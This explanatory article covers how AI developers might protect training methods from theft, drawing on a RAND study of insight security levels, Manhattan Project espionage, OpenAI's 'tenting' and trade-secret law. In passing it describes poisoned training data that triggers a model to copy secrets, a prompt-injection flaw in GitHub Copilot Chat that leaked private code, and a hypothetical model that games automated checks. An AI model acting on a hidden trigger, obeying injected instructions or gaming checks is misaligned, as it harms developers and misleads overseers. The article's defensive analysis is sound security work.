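In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI companies have "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and that thieves may already be getting some of them. He asked for more government help against espionage but gave no example of a theft. Even a 1,000-word description of a training method, which is much longer than a few lines of code, could leave in half a second under an egress limit of 100 kilobits per second.

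The same method usually exists in several forms at once, and each can leak in its own way.

| Where the method is | How it could leave | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Someone copies a repository | Access limits, logs, blocks on downloads |
| Documents, slides and chat | Someone forwards a file or photographs a screen | Fewer copies and shorter distribution lists |
| Conversation | A stranger overhears a meeting or asks friendly questions at a conference | Private rooms; staff who know which topics are secret |
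| Memory | A researcher changes jobs, takes a bribe or talks too freely | Fewer people who know the whole method; legal duties |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't match particular controls to particular kinds of secret, because a secret rarely stays in one form. Knowing what failed can also be valuable, since a rival that learns which ten ideas didn't work can save months of experiments. Those ideas may not appear anywhere in the finished code.

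### How RAND's experts rated the routes

RAND published the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on 20 July 2026. Twenty experts helped adapt the 2024 weights framework. They received worksheets on which grades of attacker could use each route and how well each defence would work. Ten met for two days in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and later collected comments on a draft.

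The researchers combined the experts' yes-or-no judgements into scores from 1 to 5. They then compared each attack's score with the score for the defences against it, and used the gaps to adjust the security levels.

The final list has 44 routes of attack in nine groups. Of these, 38 come from the weights report and six are new:

- former employees
- elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation towards a secret
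- watching or listening from outside the building
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it, such as the recorder that Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly planted at OpenAI
- shoulder surfing, or reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoned training data that makes a model copy secrets to a less secure place when it meets a trigger

Workshop participants consistently gave the highest priority to the ways secrets could leak through people. They worried about bribery, planted staff and employees who say too much. They thought that even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could exploit former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Shoulder surfing can also be easy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which hired testers obtained sensitive information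 in 91% of attempts by looking around.

These ratings match the case files, in which thieves mostly used ordinary access and other people's trust. But they are judgements, and nobody measured how often each route succeeds. The scores are also built from yes-or-no answers, so they show how many experts thought an attack was feasible, not how likely it is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but it doesn't contain them, so nobody outside the project can tell a narrow majority from a unanimous view.

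Three of the 20 experts specialised in attacks through people, but only one worked in AI research. The group was probably better at imagining how a spy would approach a researcher than at judging how a new rule would affect the researcher's work.

### What each insight security level adds

The insight security levels (ISLs) are cumulative. A developer that adopts one also has to protect its weights suitably, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. The security levels for weights and methods need not match. A developer might choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods if it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights.

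| Level | How it separates information | Main measures aimed at people |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No compartments | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover methods |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it | Security training, proper exit procedures, protected channels for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Named compartments with codewords, access lists and monitored transfers | Background checks, spot checks, software that looks for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for research |
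| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people needed for the most sensitive secrets | Travel approval, disclosure of risky relationships, compulsory leave, exit searches, review of publications |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers for the most sensitive compartments | Government-style clearance, no remote work, travel bans for some roles, possibly housing on site |

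ISL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could reach it without becoming unrecognisable, since defence contractors already work in a similar way. Most of ISL3's technical measures protect written forms of a secret. Software can block an upload or flag someone who has opened an unusual number of documents, though it will still raise false alarms. It can't detect an engineer sharing a secret in conversation.

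ISL4 reaches much further into people's lives. The company would combine records of building entry, travel, meetings and messages to look for insiders. It would also limit remote work to approved locations. Some of its other measures fit the evidence better than others:

- Travel approval addresses a route that foreign governments have used. As Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out, officials in a researcher's home country could demand research ideas before letting the researcher leave. Travellers need a way to report this without losing their jobs.
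- A "canary trap" gives people slightly different versions of a training recipe, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. This could work well on someone who forwards a document. Someone who explains the idea in their own words may leave the identifying details out.
- Compulsory leave and job rotation would do little here, because a leaked method needs no upkeep for a stand-in to notice. The stand-in may also have to learn the secret to do the job, which adds another person who could reveal it.

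The experts agreed on most of ISL1 and ISL2 and on the need for strong compartments. They disagreed about soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Specialists in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly thought them essential for defending against a state. Both sides accepted that slowing research would be a serious drawback and that strong security might require it, but they disagreed about whether protecting the secrets justified it.

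### Dr Chen and the training recipe

The study's central recommendation is compartmentalisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain it with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, on the company's data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data.

With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL2, her manager asks the training team for a summary of the part she needs. At ISL3, someone in the training team's compartment prepares that summary, and a monitored channel records the transfer. At ISL4, two people must approve it, and Chen's copy carries a hidden marker. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and two people supervise the delivery of the summary on a storage device.

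Each step protects the recipe from someone who takes over Chen's account or bribes her. ISL2, where she stops receiving details she never needed, probably brings the largest improvement for the least effort. The later steps make the summary harder to misuse, but they also make it harder for her to ask about anything important it leaves out.

In this example, the attacker always starts outside the training team. A member of that team who wants to give the recipe away still knows it at every level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a recruited insider can reveal the contents of their own compartment, so the potential loss depends heavily on how much one compartment contains.

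### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

The Manhattan Project gives some idea of what this means in practice. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted people to know only what they needed for their own jobs. Most of the more than 100,000 people who worked on the project had no idea they were helping to build an atomic bomb.

By contrast, Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, was in effect one large compartment with a fence around it. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to let the scientists there discuss one another's problems, because the design needed ideas from several fields.

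Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived at Los Alamos in 1944 with the British scientific team. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, had arrived earlier that year at 18. Both worked on the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a metal core until a nuclear chain reaction starts, and both were authorized to know about it. Each gave Soviet intelligence information about the bomb without knowing about the other. Soviet scientists could compare the two accounts, which made each more useful. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

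The compartments limited what Fuchs could reveal at first. Before moving to Los Alamos, he worked in New York on one method of enriching uranium, and by his later account he learned the importance of plutonium only after the move. Groves's rules also kept typical factory workers from learning the bomb design, but the people creating it had to know it.

Some people also have jobs that cross compartments. George Koval, a Soviet agent in the US Army, checked radiation safety at atomic plants in Tennessee and Ohio, which took him into areas most of the staff never saw. At an AI developer, executives, administrators and safety reviewers may have similarly broad access, and a recruiter has good reason to approach them first.

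The Manhattan Project is only one case, and we can't know how many more secrets would have escaped without compartments. Still, it suggests that compartments work best when a thief needs several secrets together. If a rival needs a company's data methods, model design and training software, a spy in one team can supply only part of what it needs. Compartments help less when most of the value is in a single compact idea, because anyone who works on that idea can give it away.

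### Tents at OpenAI

OpenAI has used a form of compartmentalisation it calls "tenting". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, employees could open only the projects they were cleared for. People working on o1, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that the restrictions separated code and data as well as conversations, which goes further than ISL2's informal sharing rules.

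City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. These articles follow the same *Financial Times* investigation, so they are not independent evidence. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* says the investigation drew on several people close to the company. The coverage shows that a leading developer was willing to accept some of the drawbacks of compartments, but not whether the tents prevented any leaks.

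### AI assistants that cross compartments

A developer that divides its staff into compartments can undermine that separation by giving them all an AI assistant that can read everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might complete an engineer's program with a secret method from a repository that the engineer can't open. This could happen without any misconduct by the engineer or the assistant.

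An attacker could also cause such a leak deliberately. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, that let attackers extract private source code and passwords. The attack used prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the assistant reads.

How to prevent these leaks depends on how the assistant got the secret. If the assistant looks up files to answer a question, the company can restrict it to files that the person asking may open. If the company trained the assistant on those files, the secret may be in the assistant's weights, where no permission setting can reliably block it. At ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend reviewing any use of secret material as training data and keeping the resulting model within the same security boundary as that material.

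At ISL4, they would also ban coding assistants that send data to outside companies. This does less for a frontier developer that uses its own model, because the danger then is that secrets leak between teams. The developer could run a separate copy of the assistant for each compartment, with no shared memory. It would also have to protect the conversation records, since an engineer who asks for help with a secret method creates another written description of it. But an assistant with access to only one team's code will be less helpful when a fault involves several teams.

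### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can slow people down by keeping them from understanding what their work is for. The physicist Richard Feynman told a story about a group at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing why. They solved three problems in nine months, then nine in three months after Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb. They also found better ways to run the machines, so the explanation may not account for all of the speedup, but it's hard to improve a process without knowing its purpose.

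Secrecy can also hide dangers. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, workers stored the material without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the problem on a visit. Los Alamos then sent Feynman, who insisted that the plant's staff learn enough about the material to handle it safely.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a team trains a model with a secret method that rewards it for passing automated checks. A safety researcher who doesn't know about the method may trust good test results from a model that has only learned to satisfy that kind of check. The developer can reduce this risk by giving a few safety reviewers access to every compartment and having them report to someone outside the project. These reviewers would be attractive targets for spies, as Koval's job shows, but excluding them all would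 leave each team to judge its own work.

ISL2 includes protected channels for whistleblowers. The message monitoring at ISL4 could discourage people from using them, so the developer would need to exempt reports about the managers who control the monitoring.

Strict secrecy may also mean losing good researchers. For ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of limiting some secrets to cleared US personnel. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies, and that many others would struggle to get a clearance. Removing these researchers would send their skills and knowledge abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues consider security against a rival superpower implausible, and would aim instead to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who want to publish weights on principle.

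That is a reasonable aim for weights, but it does less to protect training methods, because the most likely thieves are states and companies with plenty of computing power. A developer that follows this advice should expect to lose some of its methods to the most capable spies.

### What a leaver can take in memory

An engineer who leaves with only memories doesn't create the evidence that copying files does. When an engineer copies files before leaving, CERT's log rule might catch an email containing them, and a court can order the engineer to return them.

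American law can still protect the method as a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The secret doesn't have to be written down, and courts generally treat using a memorised secret much like using a copied one. But employees may take their general skill and experience to a new job, and it is hard to separate these from the employer's secrets. For example, a good instinct for when a training run is going wrong is probably skill, while the exact settings that fixed one run are more likely to be a secret.

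California, where several of the leading developers are based, gives departing employees a lot of freedom to join competitors. It has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872, and since 2024 its law has also covered clauses that people signed in other states. In 2002 a California appeals court rejected the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which holds that a new job can be so similar to the old one that the person will inevitably use the former employer's secrets. Some other states accept the doctrine. In 1995, for example, a federal appeals court in Illinois upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a job at a competitor for several months.

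Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can act against a threatened misuse of secrets but can't stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know. The law also protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime.

A California developer can therefore hold former employees to a confidentiality agreement and sue if it has evidence that they used or revealed a particular secret, but it usually can't keep them from joining a competitor. It can't get around this with a very broad agreement either, since in 2020 a California court refused to enforce confidentiality terms that would have kept a trader out of his profession.

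A lawsuit is hard to win without copied files. The developer has to describe the secret precisely enough for the court and the other side's lawyers to understand it, and then show that the competitor got the method from the former employee. A competitor that discovered the method independently, or worked it out from a product on sale, did nothing illegal.

A good exit interview may do more to protect algorithmic secrets than the threat of a lawsuit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realise which of the things they know are secret. The developer can go through these secrets with departing employees in person, which is safer than sending them home with a written list.

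Employers elsewhere have stronger tools. British courts can enforce reasonable non-compete clauses, and Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff there to stay out of the field for up to a year. Many methods may lose their value in that time, but the researcher is left idle for a long period. Mobility also has benefits. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that the freedom to change jobs in California helped Silicon Valley grow, because engineers spread useful knowledge between companies. Developers that lose methods through departing staff may also learn new ones from the people they hire.

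### How long a secret lasts

A strong argument against burdensome secrecy is that competitors will soon find many methods for themselves. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the reasoning model it had developed inside a tent. A reasoning model works through a problem step by step before it answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with similar abilities, and described how it had trained the model. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, Amodei also said that this innovation came first from OpenAI and then from others.

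The tent may have kept the idea quiet until the launch, but the product then showed everyone that the approach worked. The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 likewise showed every government that an atomic bomb was possible, although historians often estimate that spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The comparison with DeepSeek is not a clean test of independent discovery, since OpenAI has accused the company of training on outputs from OpenAI's models.

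Famous cases also make secrets seem shorter-lived than they are, because a method that is still secret can't become a famous case. Outsiders can easily notice that a model reasons before it answers, but a small change to the training process may leave no visible sign, and competitors might not find it for years.

Even a few months' lead in methods can be valuable. If the cost of a given level of AI ability falls about fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a developer with a six-month lead can reach that level for about half the cost.

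Keeping the group small helps preserve that lead, much as a short access list helps protect weights. If each person who knows a method had, say, a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20.

Strict compartments are worthwhile only if they protect more of a developer's lead than they lose by slowing its research. Suppose they delay each leak by six months but make research 10% slower. The delay extends the lead by six months once, while the slowdown reduces it by another 1.2 months every year. Against an equally good competitor that does its own research, the losses would cancel the gain in about five years. The policy would work better against a competitor that depends mainly on copying, since slowing the leader's research also leaves that competitor less to copy.

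Strict compartments therefore make sense for a few methods that are especially valuable or dangerous, hard to detect from outside and unlikely to occur to others soon. Most other research could stay at ISL2, where people share what their colleagues need. The developer should also review its compartments regularly, so that once a competitor has published the same method, the researchers who know it can discuss it with everyone else again.
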